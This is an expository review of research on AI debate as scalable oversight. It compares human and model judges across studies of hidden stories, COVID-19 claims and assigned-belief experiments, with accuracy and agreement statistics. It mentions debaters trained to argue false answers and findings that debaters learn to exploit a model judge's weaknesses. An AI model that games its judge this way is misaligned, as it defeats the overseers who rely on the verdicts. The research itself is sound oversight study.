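Carro and colleagues concluded that debate is a promising way for people to supervise AI, but warned against assuming that AI judges benefit too, particularly in fully automated systems where mistakes would have serious consequences. They argue that a debate's value depends on the judge's knowledge and skills. A model may know facts that most people have never come across but have less practice at weighing opposing arguments, so judging the same transcript can be a different task for a model than for a person.

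If this is right, experimenters can't safely assume that results from model judges will hold for human judges. A debate format that fails with model judges might still help people, so researchers who test only with models could abandon a useful method. A format that works with model judges might also fail with human ones.

Carro and colleagues suggested that their model judges gained so little because debate helps more when it supplies missing information than when it has to overturn an existing belief. Khan and colleagues had hidden the story from their model judges, so the debaters had much to tell them. In the newer experiment, the models probably had many of the facts already, or were wrong because the researchers had instructed them to hold a false belief.

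Supporters of the substitution view could reply that if the models gained little because they already knew the answers, they might respond much as people do when given questions they can't answer. Carro and colleagues also suggested that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. The difference between people and models would then depend partly on which model is chosen. The researchers called this interpretation tentative because they didn't vary the gap in ability directly. It also doesn't fully fit their results, because they estimated that the gap was wide for both people and the small open models, yet only people gained.

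Evidence from outside debate suggests that models can share a standard that differs from people's. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three models rated legal analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement on comprehensiveness was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at between 0.16 and 0.33. The researchers concluded that the models were consistent with one another but not with human judgment. However, the people barely agreed with one another, so their average was unreliable, and even a good substitute for one of them might have matched it poorly.

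### The testing view

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) says that debate can amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when a debater points out the bias could reach better verdicts than they would alone. A judge who welcomes arguments that confirm the bias could reach worse ones, and debaters would then do best by appealing to it. Irving and Askell didn't know which kind of judge most people are. If most people are the second kind, a model that agreed perfectly with them would be just as easy to exploit.

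They therefore proposed experiments in which people play all the roles and the experimenters know the right answer. They wanted to find out, for each task and judge, whether the winning strategy is honest. An experiment with unpracticed debaters could give false reassurance, because honesty might win only until someone learned to lie well. They would need to train the debaters first and then measure how well the judges coped with them.

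An informal trial showed how a judge can fail without any obvious bias. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson who was present sided with the liar. That person had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't notice the mistake and so didn't correct it. In a second trial, on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged the debate identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell concluded that the structure of a debate matters a great deal, though they didn't treat these trials as data.

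Irving and Askell also hoped that human judging could improve. Research on forecasting had found that some amateurs predict world events unusually well, and that training and teamwork help. The two researchers hoped to find or train similar "superjudges", and to keep AI systems from answering the kinds of questions that people judge badly.

Liu and colleagues found that the rhetorical tricks in their detective-story debates swayed people whichever side used them, so they concluded that human judging is itself a weak point in debate. They suggested checklists and explicit criteria as remedies. Their project page, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, describes a further aim, to build realistic models of how people judge. Such a model would stand in for people by reproducing their mistakes, so it would be useful for finding flaws in a debate format but a poor choice for supervising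 an AI system.

The main difficulty for the testing view is that debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving represented a human judge as a function that gives each possible answer with some probability. In this model, a debate procedure has to withstand the systematic errors that remain after repeated questioning. Wei Dai asked in a comment on the post how experiments could measure the size of those errors when many of the questions have no known answer.

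For questions about values, Irving and Askell define a good answer as what people would say if they could overcome their biases, had all the relevant knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. The standard is therefore still human judgment in principle, though no actual person fully meets it. A model's better performance on factual questions does not show that it comes closer than people do to this standard on questions of value. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) also want to strengthen human supervision, and argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have paid too little attention to how human judgments work.

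### Five questions that divide the views

The three views are categories of arguments, and many researchers accept parts of more than one. Rahman and colleagues were concerned about human bias, which is consistent with the testing view, but ended up optimistic about model judges. Carro and colleagues support the difference view, yet they scored both human and model judges against known answers. The views lead to different expectations on five questions.

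The most direct test of these views is to compare how accurately people and models judge the same debates. The substitution view would gain support if models matched or outperformed people across many subjects. The difference view would gain support if the ranking depended on whether the model already knew the subject. Poor results from both kinds of judge against skilled liars would favor the testing view. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that people were more accurate than models in every format they tried, and saw this as a limit on automated supervision. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result may not apply to current ones.

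Accuracy after a debate doesn't show what the debate contributed, so a second question is how the debate changes each judge's answer. If people and models who start out wrong move to the right answer at similar rates, a model can stand in for a person when researchers test a debate format. If debate corrects only people or only models, the difference view is stronger. The testing view would have the most support if both kinds of judge switched from right answers to wrong ones about as often as from wrong to right.

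The third question is whether irrelevant features, such as length or jargon, sway people and models equally. If models resist these features at least as well as people do, they look like acceptable substitutes. If different features sway each kind of judge, results with one are a poor guide to the other. A shared weakness is harder to classify because it would make the model better at predicting human verdicts, as the substitution view requires, but agreement between the two could then hide an error, as the testing view warns.

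Researchers also differ on how to interpret disagreement between models and people when no correct answer is known. On the substitution view, this disagreement is harmless if models differ from people no more than people differ from one another. Models that agree among themselves but consistently disagree with people would support the difference view. On the testing view, neither pattern shows who is right. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, for example, the people who were willing to adopt GPT-4's choice may have recognized a better judgment or been swayed by a confident explanation.

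The last question is whether a judge stays reliable when debaters train to win its approval. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues wrote that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict what they can do, and that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task. The substitution view holds only if model judges stay accurate under this pressure. Tricks that work on models but not on people, or the reverse, would favor the difference view, while tricks that work on both would favor the testing view.

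Kenton and colleagues cautioned that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, so a person supervising a far more capable AI might fail in different ways from the model judge. They also suggested that each generation of models might judge the next. The model would then be the intended judge, and its reliability under training would matter more than its resemblance to a person.

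## Which judges pick the right answer more often

The two fullest comparisons of accuracy produced different rankings of human and AI judges. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that people were more accurate than models at judging debates about stories that neither had read. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o was as accurate as people on claims about COVID-19, and more accurate than people when it was given a persona. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, but the reasons for the different rankings still matter when choosing a judge.

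### Debates about hidden stories

Khan and colleagues ran their human experiments between November 2023 and January 2024. They took hard questions from QuALITY, a reading test that includes science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated each question, one arguing for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't.

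A debater in this position could invent a passage that proves its case. To prevent this, a program compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and judges were told to trust only those. Each debate had three rounds. Each side was limited to 150 words per round, partly because model judges favored longer arguments. To offset position bias, the models judged every debate twice, with the sides swapped the second time.

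Much of the judges' accuracy came from the quotations. When the researchers removed them and left only the arguments, GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately, because a debater on the wrong side could lie more easily. When they left only the quotations, it judged more accurately than with both. Of the human judges who replied to a survey, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations.

The 21 human judges practiced through a training phase and five weeks of smaller experiments before the main test. They then spent four weeks on the main test, giving 953 verdicts on debates and consultancies about 47 questions. They received no feedback on their answers after the initial training.

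| Help the judge received | People | Models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% | 12 |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and models. People were already 12 points more accurate before reading any debates, so that gap isn't evidence that they are better at weighing two sides of an argument. With no help, people did somewhat better than guessing and models did not, perhaps because the wording of the questions and answers gave people clues.

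The 28-point gain for people is less exact than it looks, because the 60 percent seems to come from a separate batch of only 24 questions. If everyone guessed one more of those questions right, the average would rise by about four points.

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and models, but it helped people more if the gain is measured by the proportional drop in errors. People's error rate fell 70 percent, from 40 to 12 percent, while the models' fell 54 percent, from 52 to 24 percent.

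Khan and colleagues used a related measure for the models. They calculated how much debate closed the gap between a judge with no help and a judge that could read the story. For GPT-4-Turbo, it closed about 60 percent of the gap. The same calculation for people depends on how well they would do with the story. Readers in the original QuALITY data scored 89 percent on the hard questions. If people would score the same here, debate closed nearly the whole gap. Khan and colleagues expected them to score higher, because the questions in their study were more carefully filtered. If people would score 100 percent, debate closed 70 percent of the gap.

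People's lead was twice as large in consultancy as in debate, and the models did barely better than guessing in consultancy. Comparing judges only on consultancies would therefore have made the models look much worse than comparing them on debates. People also struggled when the consultant was wrong. The researchers read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong human verdicts. In 74 percent of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant, and in 14 percent, the judge had gone along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence.

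Poor quotations chosen by the debater on the correct side contributed to 67 percent of the human judges' errors in debates. These debaters often missed a line in the story that would have settled the question. Inattentive judging contributed to 25 percent of the errors and faulty logic to only 2 percent. (An error could have more than one cause.) People would probably have scored higher than 88 percent with better debaters. The models judged debates by the same debaters on the same questions, so weak arguments alone can't explain why they did worse than people.

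A 12-point gap on 47 questions is a difference of only five or six questions, which is weak evidence for a general ranking. The human result seems stable, though, since human judges' accuracy in debates stayed between 86 and 92 percent across the earlier batches, which used other questions and several versions of the debaters.

Combining verdicts widened the gap between human and AI judges. When the researchers pooled six people's verdicts on a debate and gave more weight to the more confident ones, accuracy rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. A majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo was about four points more accurate than a single verdict, and adding more votes didn't improve accuracy further. The two pools aren't equivalent, though, because verdicts from the same model share its biases. A panel of different models would be a fairer comparison.

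### How well confidence matched accuracy

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the verdicts it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Calibration matters for supervision because a calibrated judge's confidence shows which verdicts need a second look.

The human judges gave each verdict a confidence between 5 and 95 percent. In debates they were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than they expected. Their confidence still helped identify the reliable verdicts. When judges read a debate only after it had ended, dropping every verdict below 75 percent confidence left 65 percent of the questions, and the judges were right on 94 percent of those.

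Khan and colleagues then gave GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A and B. It was overconfident in every format. In consultancies, even its most confident verdicts were not very accurate, so a supervisor who accepted only those would still have accepted many wrong answers.

Some of this contrast may come from how the researchers measured confidence. People couldn't report more than 95 percent, so a person who was certain and always right would have counted as underconfident. The model's probabilities had no such limit. They also came from a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The researchers thought the version without that training would be better calibrated, but it picked answer A every time.

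People in the COVID-19 study were overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80 percent confidence, so human judges aren't always underconfident either. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence a judge reports and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a judge who always reports 50 percent scores 0.25. Debate improved people's score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After consultancy, people would have scored better by reporting 50 percent every time.

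### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues wanted to know whether debate helps people who already hold strong beliefs about the subject. They selected 121 claims about COVID-19, each either true or false, that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Another was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure.

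The researchers surveyed 650 people online and chose 68. Half had mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half were skeptical, which the researchers defined as believing that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. All 68 judged consultancies, but only 51 went on to judge debates, and the researchers chose those 51 for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

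In a debate session, the participant first called the claim true or false and rated their confidence. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, during which the participant could question them. The debaters could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false side. The participant saw the arguments and citations but not the pages themselves.

One claim was that most patients who recover from the virus make antibodies, which is true. A participant with mainstream beliefs first called it false, with a confidence of 61. One debater cited studies in which nearly all patients had developed antibodies. The other replied that antibody levels vary, fade over time and don't guarantee protection. The participant asked whether antibodies could last for decades, and ended up calling the claim true, with a confidence of 85. The second debater made several accurate points about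 how long antibodies last, but the claim was only about whether patients make them.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. In consultancies, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. This decline came from participants with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy fell from 63.4 to about 56 percent. They switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9 percent of their consultancies, compared with 8.6 percent of their debates. Skeptical participants improved in both formats, and debate's advantage over consultancy for them was too small to rule out chance.

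Some of debate's advantage may come from the participants rather than the format, because the researchers picked the more thoughtful ones for the debates. The 51 they chose didn't know much more about the claims, since the two groups started with similar accuracy, but they may have read the arguments more carefully.

The researchers then put models in the judge's place.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
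|---|---|
| People with mainstream beliefs | 71.1% |
| People with skeptical beliefs | 69.0% |
| All people | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

For each claim a person had judged, the researchers ran a new session instead of having the model read the earlier debate. The model asked its own questions in this session, and the debaters answered them.

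The new sessions may have put the models at a disadvantage. When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters, it became less accurate as a judge, though human judges did not. If GPT-4o has the same weakness, it might have scored higher on finished transcripts.

The scores for people and for GPT-4o without a persona are too close to rank. With 448 sessions, the data are compatible with either one truly leading by about five points. The real uncertainty is larger because each participant judged almost nine debates on average, and one person's verdicts tend to be similar.

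### What the personas changed

Each persona listed one study participant's age, gender, education, politics, religion and income, along with their yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19, such as whether masks provide real protection. The model was told in its instructions that it was this person.

The often-quoted figure of 78.5 percent comes from sessions in which the debaters also knew the persona and could tailor their arguments to it. Debaters who argued before human judges knew nothing about those judges, so the closer comparison is with the 77.3 percent that GPT-4o scored when the persona was hidden from the debaters. That is still seven points above the human judges' score.

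It's surprising that personas helped, since about half of them held beliefs that the evidence contradicts. But the prompt for judges with personas also included instructions to challenge any claim that lacked a proper citation and to notice when a debater repeated old evidence. The prompt for judges without personas included a more general request for evidence. The stricter instructions could have improved accuracy regardless of the persona.

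The beliefs in the persona may also have served as hints. Each participant judged claims that the researchers had matched to survey questions the participant had answered. A model with a mainstream persona might therefore read that its character believes people without symptoms can spread the virus, and then judge a claim about that topic. Skeptical personas would sometimes have given misleading hints. Running the stricter prompt without a persona would show how much the persona contributes.

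The personas also did not make GPT-4o's debate verdicts more like those of the people they described. The model agreed with the human participant in 67.9 percent of debates without a persona and 66.1 percent with one. In consultancies, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 percent.

### What 67.9 percent agreement means

Two judges who are each right about 70 percent of the time will often agree just because both are right. The published accuracy rates are 70.1 percent for a person and 69.8 percent for the model. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 0.701 × 0.698 = 48.9 percent of sessions and both are wrong in 0.299 × 0.302 = 9.0 percent. With only two possible verdicts, judges who are both wrong also agree, so the expected agreement is about 58 percent, compared with the actual rate of 67.9 percent.

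The observed rate is about ten points higher. Treating each verdict as simply right or wrong, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (0.679 − 0.580) / (1 − 0.580) ≈ 0.24.

This kappa is calculated from the paper's figures, assuming that the accuracy and agreement rates describe the same sessions. The judges disagreed in 32.1 percent of sessions, and exactly one of them was right in each. Adding the two accuracy rates counts those sessions once and counts a session twice if both judges were right. Under the same assumption, both judges were therefore right in (70.1 + 69.8 − 32.1) / 2 = 53.9 percent of sessions.

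| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 53.9% | 16.2% | 70.1% |
| Person wrong | 15.9% | 14.0% | 29.9% |
| Total | 69.8% | 30.2% | 100% |

People and the model were almost equally accurate, but in nearly a third of the sessions one was right and the other wrong. Both were wrong in 14 percent of sessions, more than the 9 percent expected if their errors were unrelated. The model was wrong in 47 percent of the sessions the person got wrong and 23 percent of the sessions the person got right.

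Judges can make the same errors without sharing biases, because a hard claim will mislead many kinds of judge. GPT-4o may also have argued the false side of certain claims especially well in both sessions.

The value of kappa depends on what counts as chance. The calculation above measures how much more often the two judges agree than their accuracy alone implies. The more common version compares their verdicts of true or false, regardless of which are correct. If both judges called half of the claims true, chance agreement under that version would be 50 percent and kappa would be about 0.36. This higher figure is more useful for predicting a person's verdict, while the lower figure from the calculation above is more useful for finding shared errors.

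The model with a persona resembled people even less by the stricter measure. It was right more often, so it should have agreed with them more often by chance alone, but its agreement rate was slightly lower. Its kappa is about 0.12 or 0.13, depending on which of the two persona conditions the accuracy figure comes from.

These figures don't show how closely the model would match a person on the same debate, because the two read different transcripts, which probably lowered their agreement. The right comparison for the model would be how often two people agreed on the same claim. However, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also found low agreement in a related test. It compared models' judgments about belief change with records of whether arguments had persuaded people, and found only slight agreement for every model it tested.

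### Why the rankings differ

The judges' prior knowledge probably matters most. GPT-4-Turbo scored about 50 percent without help, which suggests that it had no useful knowledge of the hidden stories and had to rely on the debate. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of text about COVID-19 and could compare the debaters' arguments with what it had learned. The human judges also knew something about the pandemic, but most had never studied questions such as whether blood pressure drugs make the disease worse.

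The evidence was also harder to check in the COVID-19 debates. In the story debates, the judge knew that a verified quotation was in the text. In the COVID-19 debates, persona judges were told to treat evidence as verified if it came with a web address, and neither people nor models could see whether the page supported the point. Skill at weighing quotations may have given people an advantage in the first study, but it would have helped less in the second.

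For many of the COVID-19 claims, the answer also depended on how the judge read the wording. In one sample session without web sources, GPT-4o had to judge the claim that most coronaviruses are more common in winter. One debater discussed the viruses that infect people, and the other pointed to the many that infect animals. GPT-4o asked what proportion of coronaviruses is seasonal and whether animal viruses count. Neither debater gave a clear figure, and GPT-4o judged the claim false, but the official answer was true. Errors like this limit any judge's score and narrow the gap between human and AI judges.

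Khan and colleagues worked for months with a small, selected group of people, while Rahman and colleagues recruited people for their beliefs and gave each of them only a few debates. People with mainstream beliefs scored just two points higher than skeptics, so skeptical beliefs explain little of the lower human score. The difference in practice may explain more of it.

A better model is a less likely explanation because, although GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4-Turbo, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B judged the COVID-19 debates just as well. In the story debates, stronger models were consistently better judges. Reasoning ability may have mattered less in the COVID-19 debates because they were too easy to settle from general knowledge or too dependent on wording.

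The studies differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show how much each factor contributed. Models do better relative to people on subjects the models already know, which is closest to what the difference view predicts. This also gives the substitution view some support, but only for questions on those subjects.

Newer models have a much larger advantage where they know the subject. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was right 90.4 percent of the time after a debate and Gemini 3 Flash 96.0 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for people. But both models had been right at least 84 percent of the time before reading anything, so most of their lead came from knowledge rather than judging. To find out whether people still judge better when neither they nor the models know the answer, researchers would have to repeat the hidden-story test with current models and new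 stories that the models could not have read in training.

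## How debate changes the minds of human and model judges

Researchers can isolate a debate's effect by asking judges for an answer before and after it. Rahman and colleagues did this with people who held firm views about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues did it with 507 people, and with models that gave more than 75,000 verdicts, on topics about which most people have only a hunch. They concluded that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. The evidence that people do so is fairly strong, but results vary too much between models to support one conclusion about all of them.

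### How the experiment worked

The researchers chose ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each topic had one pair of general claims and ten pairs of specific claims, with one true and one false claim in every pair. For supersonic aircraft, the general pair was about whether people have ever built them, and one specific pair was about US policy in the 1970s. The true specific claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Anyone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably prefer the false claim.

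Participants first chose between the general claims. The researchers called those who chose the true one "grounded" judges and those who chose the false one "erroneous" judges, and kept the two groups roughly equal. Each participant then chose between two specific claims and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They answered again after reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

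In the debate about US policy, one debater pointed out that the Concorde entered passenger service in 1976 and that US regulators had prohibited civil supersonic flight in 1973. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers had told participants not to look anything up, so the participants had to decide which account was more believable.

### What debate did for people

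Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent in the main debate group and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent in the consultancy group. The published percentages also show how many people changed their answers in each direction.

| Group | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

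People corrected their wrong answers about as often in consultancies as in debates, but those in consultancies also abandoned nearly half of their right answers, because a consultant arguing for the wrong claim had no opponent. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in debates.

The estimated 16-point gain from debate is probably too high. The main debate group started with an unusually low score, while the other four human groups started between 50.5 and 52.0 percent. People who are mostly guessing may change some answers when asked again, which would pull a low score back toward 50 percent. The study had no group that answered twice without reading anything in between, so it could not measure this effect.

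Two of the other groups can be used to check this result, because their members also judged a debate alone before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent, but neither gain was statistically significant. When all three groups are combined, accuracy among the 324 people rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. Of these, 58 switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and 25 switched from right to wrong. McNemar's statistic is (58 − 25)² / 83 = 13.1, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in ten thousand. Drift toward 50 percent can't explain this result, because the combined group started near 50 percent and finished well above it. A gain of about ten points is therefore a better estimate.

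In the main group, erroneous judges improved the most, with their accuracy rising from 20.0 to 44.4 percent. Grounded judges' accuracy rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. Each subgroup had fewer than 50 people, and neither gain was statistically significant by itself.

The debates may also have favored the truth more than real ones would. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro's team found that models persuade better when they defend what they already believe. Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew most of these facts, so the copy defending the true claim had that advantage. A debater that believed its false claim might be harder for a judge to catch.

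### What debate did for models

The researchers first tested models without assigning them any belief. The table compares the five proprietary models with the 324 people.

| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
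| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Each of these models was more accurate before the debate than people were after it. Gemini 3 Flash could have gained at most seven points, so comparing gains in percentage points puts it at a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash corrected a slightly larger share of their mistakes than people did and changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones. These shares are rough because the models judged each debate twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, so the 14 mistakes by Gemini 3 Flash may come from as few as seven claims.

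When a model is right nine times out of ten, its remaining mistakes are also probably harder to correct than a typical human mistake. Some may even be errors in the answer key, since the researchers wrote the claims themselves and no outside experts checked them. For example, they counted as true the general claim that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. A well-informed judge could dispute that, depending on what counts as an organ.

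Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, corrected only five of its 28 mistakes after debate and changed 17 right answers to wrong ones. The resulting drop in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Consultancy lowered its accuracy by a similar amount, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed. Before the debate, a model could use everything it knew. In their published prompt for the final verdict, Carro and colleagues instructed the judge to rely only on its earlier belief and the debate, not on general knowledge. A model that followed this instruction closely might give up a right answer because the debater defending it had argued badly. People received a debate to read and a question to answer, and they can't set aside what they know on request.

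The same prompt repeated the model's earlier answer, which can make a model less likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then gave them advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its earlier choice and 32.5 percent when it could not. Some of the changes it made without seeing that choice were random variation between two readings of the question.

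People remember what they answered a few minutes ago, so showing a model its earlier answer may be fairer. Whether the model saw that answer may not have mattered much in this study. Carro and colleagues left it out of their prompt for panels of judges, and Claude Sonnet 4 still changed its answer after only about 11 percent of debates, compared with 14 percent when it judged alone with the same kinds of assigned belief.

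The three small open models all became less accurate after debates. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, Llama-3.1-8B from 74.4 to 62.8 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2 to 58.6 percent. Only Gemma's decline was statistically significant. Much of the decline came from position bias. Llama was right 83.3 percent of the time when the argument for the true claim came first, which is higher than before the debate, but only 42.4 percent of the time when that argument came second. Gemma scored 67.7 and 27.3 percent in the same two orders. These models therefore favored whichever argument they read first, which is a different failure from finding false arguments more convincing.

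### Beliefs written into a prompt

Since the models already knew most of the answers, the researchers also tried giving them false beliefs. They wrote a general claim into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The prompt described the model as a judge who held this belief and should "respond authentically from this perspective". Each model judged every debate once with the true belief and once with the false one. Before the debate, its specific answers matched the assigned belief 87 percent of the time, so its average accuracy across the two beliefs started near 50 percent, as people's did.

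| Judge with a false general belief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People (main debate group) | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most of the models in the table. Its accuracy, averaged over true and false beliefs, rose from 50.3 to 60.1 percent, almost the same change as in the combined group of people. When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned a false belief, debates lowered its accuracy, but consultancies raised it from 11 to 21 percent. When it was assigned a true belief, consultancies lowered its accuracy from 92 to 75 percent. It seems to have deferred to a single adviser regardless of its assigned belief, but to have used debates to find arguments for that belief.

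Of the five proprietary models, GPT-5.2 had the largest gain without an assigned belief and the largest loss with a false one. With a true belief, it rose from 86.4 to 99.5 percent. It moved toward the assigned belief whether that belief was true or false, as if it were playing a role and the debate had given it better arguments to use.

The main objection to the results with assigned beliefs concerns the prompt, which told the model to keep to its perspective but also allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledged that models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory, and that some of the results may reflect how each model resolved the conflict.

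Other research supports the suspicion that a belief from a prompt is shallow. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3.3 70B with false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, using the most effective of 20 prompts for each claim. The model used the claims when it wrote recipes or code for an oven. But it often dropped a claim when a second model argued against it over several turns. Its internal activity when it processed the false claims also differed from its activity when it processed genuine knowledge.

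Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found something similar in the smaller Qwen3-8B. When an ordinary version of the model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source of that fact. The researchers also found words such as "false" and "incorrect" when they decoded the model's internal activity.

Two of the judges in the debate study, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, moved further toward the false claim after hearing it challenged, whereas Slocum and colleagues' model gave in. The most likely reason is that the two judges were prompted to stay in character, while Slocum and colleagues' model was not told to defend a role in a debate. If so, the debate study measured how closely each model kept to its role as well as how it weighed the arguments.

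Giving a model a role can also change its judgment, even when the role doesn't include a belief. The eight models in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* read online posts and replies and judged whether each reply would change the poster's mind. All eight predicted fewer changes of mind when they judged as outside observers than when they played the poster.

To avoid relying on instructions alone, Carro and colleagues limited the internal activity of the three open models so that it stayed close to that of a chosen character, such as someone with a lifelong fear of flying. Without a written belief, this method barely worked on Llama and Qwen, whose answers matched the intended false belief only 34 and 37 percent of the time. In Gemma it also damaged true knowledge. The method therefore didn't settle whether the models in the main experiment were role-playing.

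### Panels and mixed rooms

Voting produced the highest scores for people. The researchers formed 72 groups of three from participants who happened to have read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the after-debate figure to 65.3 percent.

Groups gained 19 points, but their members gained only 13 individually, so the group result doesn't mean that they learned more than other participants. Majority voting moves accuracy further from 50 percent. If three people judge independently and each has a 45 percent chance of being right, their majority is right 42.5 percent of the time. If each has a 60 percent chance, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. A rise of 15 points for individuals therefore becomes a rise of 22 points for groups.

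Talking in small groups for three to ten minutes after the debate did not make people more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Model panels gained little from voting. In one version, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged each debate, two assigned the same belief and the third assigned the opposite. The majority vote was right 50.5 percent of the time before the debate and 53.8 percent after it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers gave the two agreeing judges a true belief in exactly half of the panels, so a score near 50 percent mostly reflects the design.

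Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Some of this decline occurred because the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1 percent of cases. But over half of the judges in the minority did change their answer when the panel had to agree, compared with 5 percent of those in the majority.

Panels that mixed different models did better than panels that used a single model. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in mixed panels, while accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent in uniform ones. Outnumbered judges in mixed panels gave up wrong answers 27.8 percent of the time and right answers 11.1 percent. In uniform panels, they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, although this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also gave the judges in mixed panels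 different demographic personas, so they couldn't tell whether the models or the personas caused the difference between mixed and uniform panels.

Increasing the panels from three judges to seven produced no significant improvement, possibly because the judges made many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families labeled how pairs of sentences related to each other, and their mistakes overlapped so much that the nine votes carried only about as much information as two independent ones. Copies of a single model probably share even more of their mistakes.

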